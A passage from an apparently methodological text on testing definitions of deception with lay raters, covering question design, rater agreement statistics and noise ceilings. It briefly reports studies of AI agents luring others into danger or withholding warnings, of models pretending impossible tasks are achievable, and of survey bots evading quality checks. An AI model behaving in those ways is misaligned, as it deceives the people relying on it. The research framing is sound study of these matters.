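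Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed with the statement that the speaker lied. The average was above the midpoint for ten stories, below it for one, and not clearly on either side for three. The most common rating was 7 for ten of the fourteen stories, although the averages were mostly between 4 and 5.5. Many participants distinguished sharply between stories in a way the averages don't show, with 78 of the 185 giving the lowest rating to at least one story and the highest to another.

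Yes-or-no answers and ratings usually put stories in a similar order. In their first experiment, with 471 participants, Viebahn and colleagues used both formats for eight insincere questions, and all eight were judged to be lies in both. Among people who judged only lying, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the share of "yes" answers and the average rating across the eight stories. This is reassuring, but at least 85% of people called each question a lie, so the results from the two formats had little room to differ.

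Answer labels such as "completely agree" and "definitely did" measure how sure a rater is that the speaker lied, rather than how much he lied. A rater can be certain that Sam deceived Luca only slightly. To test a definition that returns degrees, such as belief misalignment, researchers should ask "How much did Sam deceive Luca?" and offer answers from "not at all" to "completely". For a definition that only classifies an act as deceptive or not, yes-or-no answers are enough.

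Some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Turri and Turri dealt with this by asking half their participants about telling the truth instead of lying. This won't work for deceiving, because it has no exact opposite. In the disbelieved lie, Sam isn't honest with Luca, but under most definitions he doesn't deceive him either. A control story is a better check. Viebahn and colleagues included one in which a man sincerely and correctly tells a colleague when a meeting is, and 8% to 13% of people still said that he lied. If a similar share say that Sam deceives Luca when he truthfully tells him about a garage, then 10% answering "yes" to the honest mistake would be no more than the background rate.

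### Letting raters say that an attempt failed

A "tried to but failed" option is more natural for deceiving than for lying. On the subjective view, a lie is complete once the liar has spoken. On the traditional account of deceiving, the listener also has to end up with a false belief, so an attempt can easily fail. Raters seem to accept this. When the human receptionist's statement in Kneer's hotel story happened to be true, almost everyone said he intended to deceive the guest, but few said he did.

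Even so, asking about the attempt in a separate question is safer than combining it with whether it succeeded in one option. "Tried to deceive Luca but failed" assumes that someone can try to deceive without deceiving. Most definitions allow this, but a rater who thinks that saying something you disbelieve is already deceiving would face the same confusing choice as someone with a subjective concept of lying. With two questions, that rater can answer "yes" to both.

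Researchers who still prefer combined options should first try them on a story with an obvious answer, as Wiegmann and colleagues did with the promise. Something should go wrong in the story, so a plain lie isn't enough. The contrasting options gave the expected result for Karen's false statement, and the problem appeared only when her attempt went wrong. For example, Sam promises to email Luca the floor plan, but the email never arrives. If many raters say that Sam tried to make a promise but failed to make one, the format is unsuitable.

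### Asking about blame

Raters who want to condemn the speaker need another way to do it. This seems more important for Sam than for Jacob, who was protecting a friend and whom many participants may have admired.

In a separate question, Wiegmann and colleagues asked participants to judge the speaker's behaviour morally. Stories in which people judged the behaviour more harshly tended to get higher ratings for lying (an absolute correlation of 0.58). But Robert's remark about the kiss, which got the harshest moral judgement of the fourteen stories, averaged 5.3 for lying, while a story judged less harshly averaged 6.6. Lying ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.87, with how far people thought the speaker had committed himself to the false claim.

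If blame correlates with the answers, blame may be distorting them, or people may blame Sam because they think he deceived Luca. To find out which, the researcher can change how blameworthy Sam is while keeping the formal variables fixed. In one version of the believed lie, Sam wants the sale to pay for a sports car, and in the other, for his daughter's operation. Every definition gives the same result for both. If many more raters say that he deceived Luca in the sports car version, the question is partly measuring disapproval.

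The blame question works best if raters can see it before they answer the question about deceiving. Raters who don't know they can criticise Sam later may use their first answer to do so. But thinking about blame could influence the main answer. Wiegmann and colleagues checked for this by asking one group about lying before the other questions and another group after them. They found no significant difference in the ratings for lying. Order and framing also raise a more general objection to using such judgements as evidence, which a check like this can't answer.

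### A question set for Sam and Luca

Raters read one vignette, which stays on the screen, and see the first four questions together. The other two questions are on a second page, along with the questions about what raters took the variables to be.

1. **"Did Sam deceive Luca about the garage?" (yes or no)** This is the only answer that the researcher compares with the definition's verdict. "About the garage" stops raters from judging the rest of what Sam said.
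2. **"Did Sam try to deceive Luca about the garage?" (yes or no)** Raters can recognise a failed attempt here without having to say that Sam succeeded.
3. **"Did Sam lie to Luca?" (yes or no)** Raters who think that a true statement can't be a lie can say so here, and still say that it deceived Luca.
4. **"How wrong was what Sam did, if at all?" (0 to 10)** This gives disapproval a place of its own.
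5. **"How sure are you of your answer about whether Sam deceived Luca?" (0 to 10)** Without this question, a forced "yes" from someone who can't decide would look the same as a confident one.
6. **"Why did you give that answer?" (a text box)** Some of Turri and Turri's participants explained that a speaker whose statement was true had "lied to herself" or "lied about knowing". A rater might similarly decide that Sam deceived Luca about what the floor plan shows, which is a different proposition from the one under test.

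The first three questions measure different things. The table shows the answers for the six cases under the traditional account of deceiving and the usual philosophical definition of lying.

| Case | Deceived? | Tried to deceive? | Lied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | No | No | No |
| Disbelieved lie | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth | Yes | Yes | No |
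| Accidental truth | No | Yes | Yes on the subjective view, no on the objective view |
| Lucky falsehood | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The survey software should shuffle the order of the first three questions and the order of "yes" and "no". If the definition gives degrees of deception, a separate group of raters should answer "How much did Sam deceive Luca about the garage?" instead of the first question.

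A smaller, randomly chosen group should see only the first question, to test whether the other questions change the answers to it. Suppose that for the accidental truth, 45% of this group say that Sam deceived Luca, but only 15% of those who see the full set do. Under the 70% rule in the sample plan, the full-set result supports a definition under which Sam did not deceive Luca, because 85% agree. The single-question result supports neither verdict, because only 55% say he did not deceive Luca. The written explanations may show that people in the smaller group said "yes" to acknowledge the attempt, but the 15% figure isn't necessarily the right one. Unless the plan specifies in advance which format decides, the researcher should report both results and count the case neither for nor against the definition.

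## Recruiting raters and measuring how far they agree with each other

Testing the ordinary concept of deceiving requires raters who haven't just learned a definition of it. Several recent studies of deception by AI systems instead use trained annotators, usually two or three people who apply a written set of rules, or rubric. Training people on a rubric usually makes them agree more, but that agreement can't show that the rubric captures the ordinary concept.

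### Lay panels and trained annotators

Suppose a researcher teaches ten people the rule that a speaker deceives a listener by making him believe something false. They then read the honest mistake, in which Sam trusts a faulty floor plan, and all ten answer that Sam deceived Luca. If the rule had also required the speaker to know the truth, all ten would have answered that Sam didn't deceive him. They agree perfectly in both cases, but only because they are applying the rule they learned.

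Training raters makes sense when the study isn't testing the rule they apply. Oren and colleagues had two doctors judge whether clinical vignettes contained certain features. The doctors first rated six practice vignettes and discussed any disagreements with the researchers until they agreed. In a test of deception, trained annotators could similarly check that every vignette states what Sam believes, but they shouldn't then decide whether he deceives Luca.

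Researchers should tell the lay panel only to read the story and answer the questions, without explaining "deceive". Raters should also work separately. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) requires this of any data used to measure reliability, and adds that other researchers should be able to find similar raters elsewhere. People who wrote a definition don't meet that condition, and neither do colleagues who have heard them explain it.

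*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement, lists vague instructions, too little training and a subjective task as possible causes of low agreement. If lay raters disagree, the researcher can rewrite an unclear vignette or question. But training the raters more would remove the differences in people's concepts of deception that the test is supposed to measure.

### Checking that raters understood the story

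An attention check is an instruction, such as "choose 7 on this line", meant to catch people who click without reading. A comprehension check asks about facts in the story. Exclusion rules vary. *Thriving from Work Questionnaire*, a survey of American workers, excluded anyone who failed two of three attention checks. *Psychotherapy Access Barriers and Interest in Digital Mental Health Interventions* excluded anyone who got more than one comprehension question wrong after two attempts.

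A good comprehension question for the Sam and Luca pair is "What did Sam's floor plan show?", because a rater who gets it wrong has in effect judged the other story in the pair. It should come after the main judgement, because asking it earlier would draw raters' attention to the detail that matters. The exclusion rule should cover only facts that the story states and that a careful reader has no reason to doubt, so it shouldn't cover Luca's trust in Sam.

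The researcher should fix the exclusion rule in advance and report how many people it excludes in each version. If it excludes 20% of raters for the honest mistake and 5% for the believed lie, the remaining groups may differ in how carefully they read, so a difference in their answers could not be attributed to Sam's belief alone.

Comprehension checks also catch people who can't read the story well. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher reports that answers that looked bot-written came from people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

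### Answers written by language models

These checks are much less useful against language models. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed a set of standard quality checks 99.8% of the time across 6,000 trials. The study showed that an agent could take surveys undetected, but it did not measure how many were doing so.

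Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how much of a problem AI agents are on these platforms. They tested 12 detection methods on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that flagged many agents but few people. The most effective method checked for unusually fast or evenly paced typing and for suspicious pasting. Another used instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads but a person doesn't see.

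Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6.0% on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the in-person figure, to 41.0% on a service that recruits from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These shares aren't exact counts of agents, because some of the failures may have been people pasting text from elsewhere, and one agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught. That agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so there would be little financial incentive to use it.

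A person can also take the survey but ask a chatbot for some of the answers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT weekly, to 712,930 survey submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. The true figure could be higher, because the study didn't cover the workers' use of other chatbots, or lower, because it left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

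Other studies give higher figures. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of responses written with a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though it surveyed only 250 people in total. Of 100 researchers who had collected free text online, 44 reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) that they had seen answers written by language models. Their reports don't conflict with the 1% figure, because a researcher would need to find only one such answer in a large study to report having seen them.

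How much this affects a test of a definition depends on the platform. Suppose people are evenly split on a case, but a language model always answers "no". If the model wrote 6% of the answers, the share of "no" would rise from 50% to 53%. If it wrote 41%, the share would rise to 70.5%, enough to reach the 70% threshold in the sample plan. The raters would also seem to agree more than they do, because the model's answers all match.

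Yes-or-no questions don't prevent raters from using AI. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included help with choices, ratings or other fixed answers, while Prolific's detector covers only free text. The text box in the question set for Sam and Luca gives the researcher some typing to analyse, but a rater could ask a chatbot whether Sam deceived Luca and then write the explanation unaided. Analysing the typing is still better than judging the writing style. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a particular person, but that some of these agents could still be detected from their behaviour.

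Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste may help, but Xu and Malkin found that such measures reduced the use of language models without necessarily improving the data. The researcher should therefore choose a platform with a low failure rate, use several tests, and report the results with and without the flagged answers.

### Agreement on ten vignettes

In the following invented data, ten raters judge, yes or no, whether the speaker deceived the listener in each of ten vignettes, A to J.

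| Vignette | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreeing pairs of raters | 45 | 45 | 36 | 36 | 29 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 36 | 45 |

Ten raters form 45 pairs. For vignette E, eight raters said "yes" and two said "no", so 29 of the 45 pairs agree (28 on "yes" and one on "no"). Over all ten vignettes, 348 of the 450 pairs agree, so the percent agreement is 77%.

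That figure is hard to interpret on its own because people who tossed a coin for every answer would agree half the time. Most other measures correct for this by comparing the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Cohen's kappa uses this formula for two raters, with P_e calculated from how often each says "yes". Hayes and Krippendorff criticise it because it can be higher when one rater says "yes" more often than the other. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 vignettes, 40 with "yes" and 40 with "no". If each says "yes" to 10 of the 20 on which they disagree, kappa is 0.60. If one rater says "yes" to all 20, kappa is 0.62, although that rater is clearly more willing to call a vignette deceptive.

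Fleiss's kappa works for any number of raters and pools their answers before calculating P_e. Of the 100 answers in the invented data, 58 are "yes", so

P_e = 0.58² + 0.42² = 0.513

κ = (0.773 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513) = 0.53

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It is defined as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Here 22.7% of pairs disagree. To find D_e, imagine drawing two of the 100 answers without putting the first one back. They differ with probability 2 × (58/100) × (42/99) = 0.492, so

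α = 1 − 0.227 / 0.492 = 0.54

Alpha is slightly higher than Fleiss's kappa only because of the 99, and the difference disappears as the number of answers grows. Alpha is more flexible, though, because it can handle missing answers and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when near misses counted as smaller disagreements, but 0.48 when every mismatch counted the same.

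The intraclass correlation (ICC) is meant for scores, such as answers to "How much did Sam deceive Luca?" It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between vignettes:

ICC = variance between vignettes / (variance between vignettes + variance within vignettes)

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the invented data give 0.146 / (0.146 + 0.113) = 0.56. This version applies when each vignette has its own random set of raters. If the same people rate every vignette, the researcher should use the version that treats the raters as a sample from a larger population, because the test is about ordinary speakers in general. An ordinary correlation between raters isn't a good substitute, because it can be perfect even when they never agree, as when one rater answers 1, 2 and 3 where another answers 3, 4 and 5.

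Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no answers with a share p of "yes", it is

P_e = 2p(1 − p)

For the invented data this is 0.487, and AC1 is 0.56.

| Measure | When it fits | Result for A to J |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Yes-or-no answers or categories, alongside another measure | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, with the same two raters throughout | Not applicable |
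| Fleiss's kappa | Categories, with the same number of raters for each vignette | 0.53 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or scales, with any number of raters and missing answers | 0.54 |
| ICC | Scores on a scale | 0.56 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories where one answer is rare, alongside kappa | 0.56 |

The results corrected for chance are close together because "yes" and "no" are almost equally common.

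### One rater and the average of ten

A kappa of 0.53 may seem low when eight of the ten vignettes have a clear majority. But kappa describes how well one rater's answers match another's, while a test of a definition usually relies on the average of many raters. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability r of one rater into the reliability of the average of k raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

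With r = 0.53 and k = 10, the result is 5.3 / 5.77 = 0.92. If the researcher recruited another ten people from the same population, their averages for the ten vignettes should correlate with the first group's at about 0.92.

Averaging across raters also makes real ratings more reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a paper on calibrating judgements made by language models, alpha was 0.571 for a single human annotator's grades, while the reliability of the panel averages was 0.802. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel of three would be enough for that increase.

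The average rating can be highly reliable even when individual raters agree only weakly. If r were only 0.10, the average of 100 raters would still have a reliability of about 0.92. The researcher should therefore report both r and the reliability of the average, so that readers can tell a small group that mostly agrees from a large one that barely does.

Ten raters can also be too few to judge a single vignette. Eight of ten raters said "yes" to E, but the 95% confidence interval for the share in the wider population runs from 49% to 94%, so a researcher who uses the 70% threshold couldn't be confident that E passes it. If 80 of 100 raters had said "yes", the interval would run from 71% to 87%. About a hundred raters per vignette is a reasonable minimum when a verdict depends on a threshold like this, and a vignette with a share closer to 70% needs more.

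### When one answer is rare

Suppose that two raters judge 100 items sampled from ordinary conversations, few of them deceptive. They both say "yes" to 2 and "no" to 90. Of the other 8, each says "yes" to 4 that the other rejects. They agree on 92% of the items, but each says "yes" only 6% of the time, so chance agreement is already high:

P_e = 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887

κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

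If "yes" and "no" had been equally common, with 46 agreements on each and the same 8 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.84. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this effect kappa's paradox and point to AC1 as a better measure. For the 100 items, AC1 is 0.91.

But the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which items deserve a "yes". Each rater said "yes" to six items, and only two of those items were the same. If the researcher wants to know whether people can recognise the same deceptive statements, the raters did badly.

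AC1 also has a high baseline in this case. If each rater had picked six of the 100 items at random, they would agree on about 89% of the items on average, giving an AC1 of 0.87. The two raters' 0.91 is only slightly higher. Hayes and Krippendorff want zero to mean that the answers are unrelated to the items, and by that standard AC1 is misleading here.

The gap can be just as large in practice. For one rare judgement in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators said "yes" in 11.8% of cases, and the same answers gave a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. Readers who saw only one of these figures would get a very different impression depending on which it was, so researchers should report both, along with the raw counts, which let readers work out how often raters agreed on "yes".

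Including more of the rare cases would be better still. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-analysis program, suggests using enough items that raters would agree on each answer at least five times by chance. That takes 20 items if each rater says "yes" half the time, but about 1,400 if each says "yes" 6% of the time.

### Where 0.667 and 0.80 come from

Researchers often treat ratings as reliable if alpha is at least 0.80, and as good enough for tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs are arbitrary and come from Klaus Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, in which trained people sort newspaper articles, broadcasts and other material into categories. An alpha of 0.80 means the raters disagree a fifth as often as chance would predict, and 0.667 means a third as often.

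Other conventions use different limits. James notes that researchers often want an ICC above 0.75, and that the popular labels for kappa, from "poor" to "almost perfect", aren't universally accepted. The labels also can't be carried over from one measure to another. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' ratings showed "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.565) but "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the labels to AC1 for this reason.

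The cut-offs suit content analysis better than a test of a folk concept. In content analysis, one person's label often goes straight into the data, so it matters whether another person would have chosen the same one. In the invented data, alpha for a single rater is 0.54, below both cut-offs, but the average of ten raters is stable enough to compare with a definition's outputs.

A researcher could also pass a cut-off by removing difficult vignettes. Removing F and G, on which the raters split evenly, raises alpha from 0.54 to 0.70. Vignettes like these may be the ones that definitions classify differently, so removing them could make the test less useful even though it would look more reliable.

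Whatever the cut-off, a single agreement figure can be very uncertain. In the newspaper example from Hayes and Krippendorff, alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a probability of about 95% that the true value was below 0.80 and about 1% that it was below 0.70, so whether the ratings were reliable enough depended on the standard the research required. For the invented data, recalculating kappa ten times, leaving out a different vignette each time, gives an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Ten vignettes are too few to say much about agreement in general, and adding raters wouldn't solve that problem.

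### Agreement in three deception studies from 2026

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents choose between four rooms. Three rooms contained food and one was a "death room", which only one agent could identify. The researchers sorted that agent's behaviour into eight categories, such as luring another agent into the death room or withholding a warning. Three human annotators classified 24 of the 392 games using the same rubric as the automatic classifier. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.71 across the eight categories and 0.76 when the categories were reduced to honest, deceptive and mixed.

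The paper describes this agreement as tentative by the usual cut-offs and notes that the interval around alpha is wide. With 24 games and eight categories, there were only three games per category on average. Most of the remaining disagreement between the annotators and the classifier came from two details of the rubric: who had first proposed the plan that endangered another agent, and whether a deceptive act still counted if the agent gave a warning later. These disagreements are about how to apply a complicated rule, so they don't show whether people have different concepts of deception. Even an alpha of 1 wouldn't show that people share the rubric's concept, because under the rubric an agent that says nothing about the death room can count as deceptive.

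In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) had two experts label 600 responses from a language model, 120 in each of five subject areas. They measured how far the experts agreed on the responses using percent agreement and Cohen's kappa.

| Subject area | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 96.7% | 0.933 |
| Healthcare | 95.8% | 0.913 |
| Social interactions | 94.2% | 0.877 |
| Entertainment | 94.2% | 0.868 |
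| Education | 78.3% | 0.554 |
| Overall | 91.8% | 0.836 |

The overall kappa doesn't show the problem with education, which accounts for 26 of the 49 disagreements. Rare labels can't explain this problem, because 42.5% of the education responses were finally labelled "deceptive". Cai and colleagues say it was hard to tell deliberate vagueness from the simplification that teaching requires. The experts settled their disagreements by discussion, which gave every response a final label but didn't make the original judgements more reliable. Anyone using these labels to test a definition should therefore report the results for education separately.

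*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied deception by language models in software work. Two researchers independently labelled 100 responses, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 92% of the 50 responses to impossible requests, where the model might pretend that the task was achievable, and on 90% of the 50 responses to requests for help in misleading someone else.

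These are raw percentages, so their meaning depends on how common each label was. For the 50 responses to requests for help, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 if half were deceptive, but 0.44 if nine in ten were.

The rubric also counts a response as deceptive if it helps the user mislead someone, even if the model warns the user against doing so. Ordinary speakers might say that the user is deceiving people and the model is only helping. The two researchers' agreement shows that they could apply the rule consistently, but testing whether it matches the ordinary concept would require judgements from people who haven't read it.

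## Measuring how far the definition agrees with the raters

In the invented data for vignettes A to J, ten raters judged whether the speaker deceived the listener. Suppose a yes-or-no definition classifies the same vignettes as follows.

| Vignette | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Definition's verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
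| Raters who agree with the verdict | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Eight of the vignettes have a majority answer, and the definition matches it in six. The bottom row totals 70 matches in 100 answers, so the definition agrees with a single rater 70% of the time on average. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the correlation between the definition's verdicts and the share of "yes" answers is about 0.50.

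### Reading 70% against 84% and 77%

A definition gives one verdict per vignette, so wherever raters disagree, it has to disagree with some of them. The best it can do is give the majority answer every time. That would match 84 of the 100 answers, so the noise ceiling is 84%. A rule that always gives "yes" would match 58. The definition matches 70, so it covers 12 of the 26 points between that baseline and the ceiling.

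The missing 14 points all come from vignettes E and I. A "yes" for E would have matched six more raters, and a "no" for I would have matched eight more. The definition loses no points on F and G, because either verdict matches five raters.

The raters agree with each other 77% of the time, which is how often a randomly chosen person would agree with them. The definition agrees with them only 70% of the time. A definition could score above 77%, although researchers often treat agreement between people as the maximum. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that agreement between two human markers understates what a perfect scoring program could achieve, because both markers make errors.

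The 84% is slightly too high, because it comes from the same answers it is compared with. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) adds a lower bound by predicting each participant's answers from everyone else's. In the invented data, the majority of the other nine raters predicts the tenth rater's answer 74% of the time. The whole drop comes from F and G, where removing any rater leaves a 5–4 majority for the answer that rater didn't give. The ceiling for new raters is therefore probably between 74% and 84%.

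Agreement with the majority (six out of eight) is easier to explain, but it treats a 6–4 split like a unanimous vote. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) recommend scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. If 60% of people would say "yes" to each item, a rule that always gives "yes" agrees with a single rater 60% of the time on average, but its agreement with the majority approaches 100% as the panel grows. Their advice doesn't always apply to questions that have a true answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, which a biopsy can check. Raters' judgements about the ordinary concept of deceiving can't be checked in a similar way, so the average agreement with a single rater is the better main figure.

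### Could the definition stand in for a rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with individual raters into a formal test. It was designed to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators, but it can also be applied to a definition. The researcher leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each vignette, whether the definition or that rater agrees with more of the remaining raters. In the invented data, the definition does at least as well as the omitted rater in 83 of 100 comparisons, and the rater does at least as well as the definition in 87.

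The original test gives the model a small advantage because using a model is cheaper than paying a person. That reason doesn't apply to a definition, so the researcher should set the advantage to zero. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, so ten vignettes are too few.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a version for studies in which different people rate different vignettes. It repeatedly draws a small panel of raters for each vignette, replaces one member with the definition, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. With panels of three, this replacement would lower average agreement from 77% to 72%.

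Overall agreement can also look good only because the raters disagree so much with each other. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared a language model with people who judged whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of sentence pairs, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority answer and the model's, so the model seemed as good as a person. But on the 58% of pairs where all the people agreed, the model gave a different answer about one time in nine. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the results by how much the raters agree. In the invented data, the definition matches the raters on all three unanimous vignettes, but not on vignette I, where nine out of ten raters agree.

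### Scoring a definition that gives degrees

For a graded definition such as belief misalignment, the usual measure is Pearson's correlation between the definition's outputs and the average ratings, which Abdulhai and colleagues used in 2025. It is 1 when the outputs plotted against the ratings lie on a rising straight line. Rank correlation measures only whether the definition and the raters put the vignettes in the same order, so it suits a definition whose units have no everyday meaning. It is harder to interpret when there are many ties, which are common with simple definitions. For example, belief misalignment is +0.45 in three of the six variants of the Sam and Luca game.

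Noise in the ratings limits either correlation. Even a definition that returned the exact share of "yes" answers in the whole population would not correlate perfectly with the answers of ten people. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the highest possible Pearson correlation as

ceiling = √[(variance of the vignette averages − average sampling variance) / variance of the vignette averages]

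The sampling variance is how much a vignette's average would vary from one group of raters to another. For A to J, the ceiling is √[(0.157 − 0.011) / 0.157] = 0.96. The reliability of the average was about 0.92, and the ceiling is its square root.

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling corrects it for unreliable ratings. Here the correction raises the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.52, so noise in the ratings explains almost none of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. The correction can be much larger when each item has few ratings. For ratings of how safe streets look, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives a ceiling of 0.366 with one rating per picture, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty.

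Three details affect how to read a ceiling:

- A yes-or-no definition can't return a value such as 0.8, so it has a lower limit than a graded one. The best possible verdicts on A to J correlate with the shares at 0.90.
- Uto also calculates a "human-like" ceiling, for a program that makes errors as large as one rater's. With a single-rater reliability of 0.53, it is √(0.53 × 0.92) = 0.70, so the definition's 0.50 falls short of this too.
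- *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the reliability itself as the upper limit. By Uto's derivation the limit is its square root, so a good definition could score above the supposed maximum.

Estimated ceilings can also be too low. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, found that four common methods of estimating the ceiling for brain recordings underestimate it, each in different settings. A definition that seems to have reached the ceiling may therefore still have room to improve.

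**Area under the curve.** The AUC is the probability that the definition gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher value than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If we take the majority answers as correct, A to J include five deceptive cases and three honest ones, which make 15 pairs. The definition orders eight pairs correctly, ties on six and gets one wrong, so its AUC is 11/15, or 0.73.

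**Calibration.** If a definition's output is meant to be the share of people who would say "yes", about 70% of raters should say "yes" to the cases where it returns 0.7. Belief misalignment isn't on this scale, so the researcher first has to use other cases to fit a curve that converts it into expected shares. Cross-entropy penalises poor calibration. It is the average of −log(p) over all the raters' answers, where p is the probability the definition gave to the rater's answer, and a lower score is better. For E, where eight of ten raters said "yes", an output of 0.8 scores 0.50 and an output of 0.4 scores 0.84.

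### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose a second definition gives each vignette a value equal to half its share of "yes" answers, so A and B get 0.5, C and D get 0.45, and so on down to 0 for J. Its Pearson correlation, rank correlation and AUC are all 1. But if only values above 0.5 count as deception, the definition classifies none of the ten vignettes as deceptive. Its verdicts then match 42% of the answers, fewer than if it had always given "yes". With a threshold of 0.3, its verdicts match 84% of the answers, which is the ceiling.

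Lin's concordance correlation, which Uto uses as an approximation, detects this kind of fault:

concordance = r × 2s₁s₂ / [s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²]

Here r is Pearson's correlation, and s and m are the standard deviation and mean of each set of numbers. For the halved values, r is 1 but the concordance is 0.54. If the definition's values were instead all 0.3 too high, r would still be 1 and the concordance would be 0.76. The concordance makes sense only when the outputs and the ratings are on the same scale.

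A good overall correlation can also hide poor agreement on one kind of case. Cumlin tested a program that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.873 overall, against a ceiling of 0.954, but only 0.392 for recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceiling for those recordings was also lower, at 0.701, so unreliable ratings explain only part of the drop. For deception, a similar check would mean calculating the correlation and its ceiling separately for lies, honest mistakes and misleading truths.

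### Matched pairs locate the fault

These figures don't show why the definition is wrong about E and I. Suppose the definition counts a case as deception whenever belief misalignment, calculated with the naive listener, is above zero. A and I are the finished pair from earlier, in which Sam's floor plan is either right or wrong. C and E differ only in what Sam tells Luca. In C he says there is a garage, and in E he truthfully says that the last owner kept two cars there. In both cases, Luca becomes almost certain that there is a garage.

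| Pair | What changes | "Yes" answers | Definition's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and I | Sam knows there is no garage, or wrongly believes there is one | 10, then 1 | Yes, then yes |
| C and E | Sam states that there is a garage, or only implies it | 9, then 8 | Yes, then no |

The two errors have opposite causes. With I, the definition leaves out Sam's belief, which changes the raters' answers by 90 percentage points. With E, the definition's result depends on a variable that barely affects the raters' answers, because the naive listener learns nothing from the remark about the cars.

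Ten raters are enough to establish the first fault but not the second. If different people read C and E, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 10 points runs from about −21 to +41, so the wording might matter a lot. With 100 raters per version and the same shares, the interval would run from about 0 to 20.

If each pair has several stories, the researcher can plot the results for each one separately. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) does this for a published experiment on whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret when the person acted intentionally. The experiment used 20 pairs of vignettes, but the published results gave only the two averages, 2.55 and 3.20, which differed significantly. The effect was significant in only 11 of the 20 pairs. It was largest for a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables, and Simonsohn suspects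 that people favored revealing the deliberate cutting to get him help. A plot for the faulty floor plan might similarly show one story in which raters blamed the seller for something other than deceiving.

### Many answers about few stories

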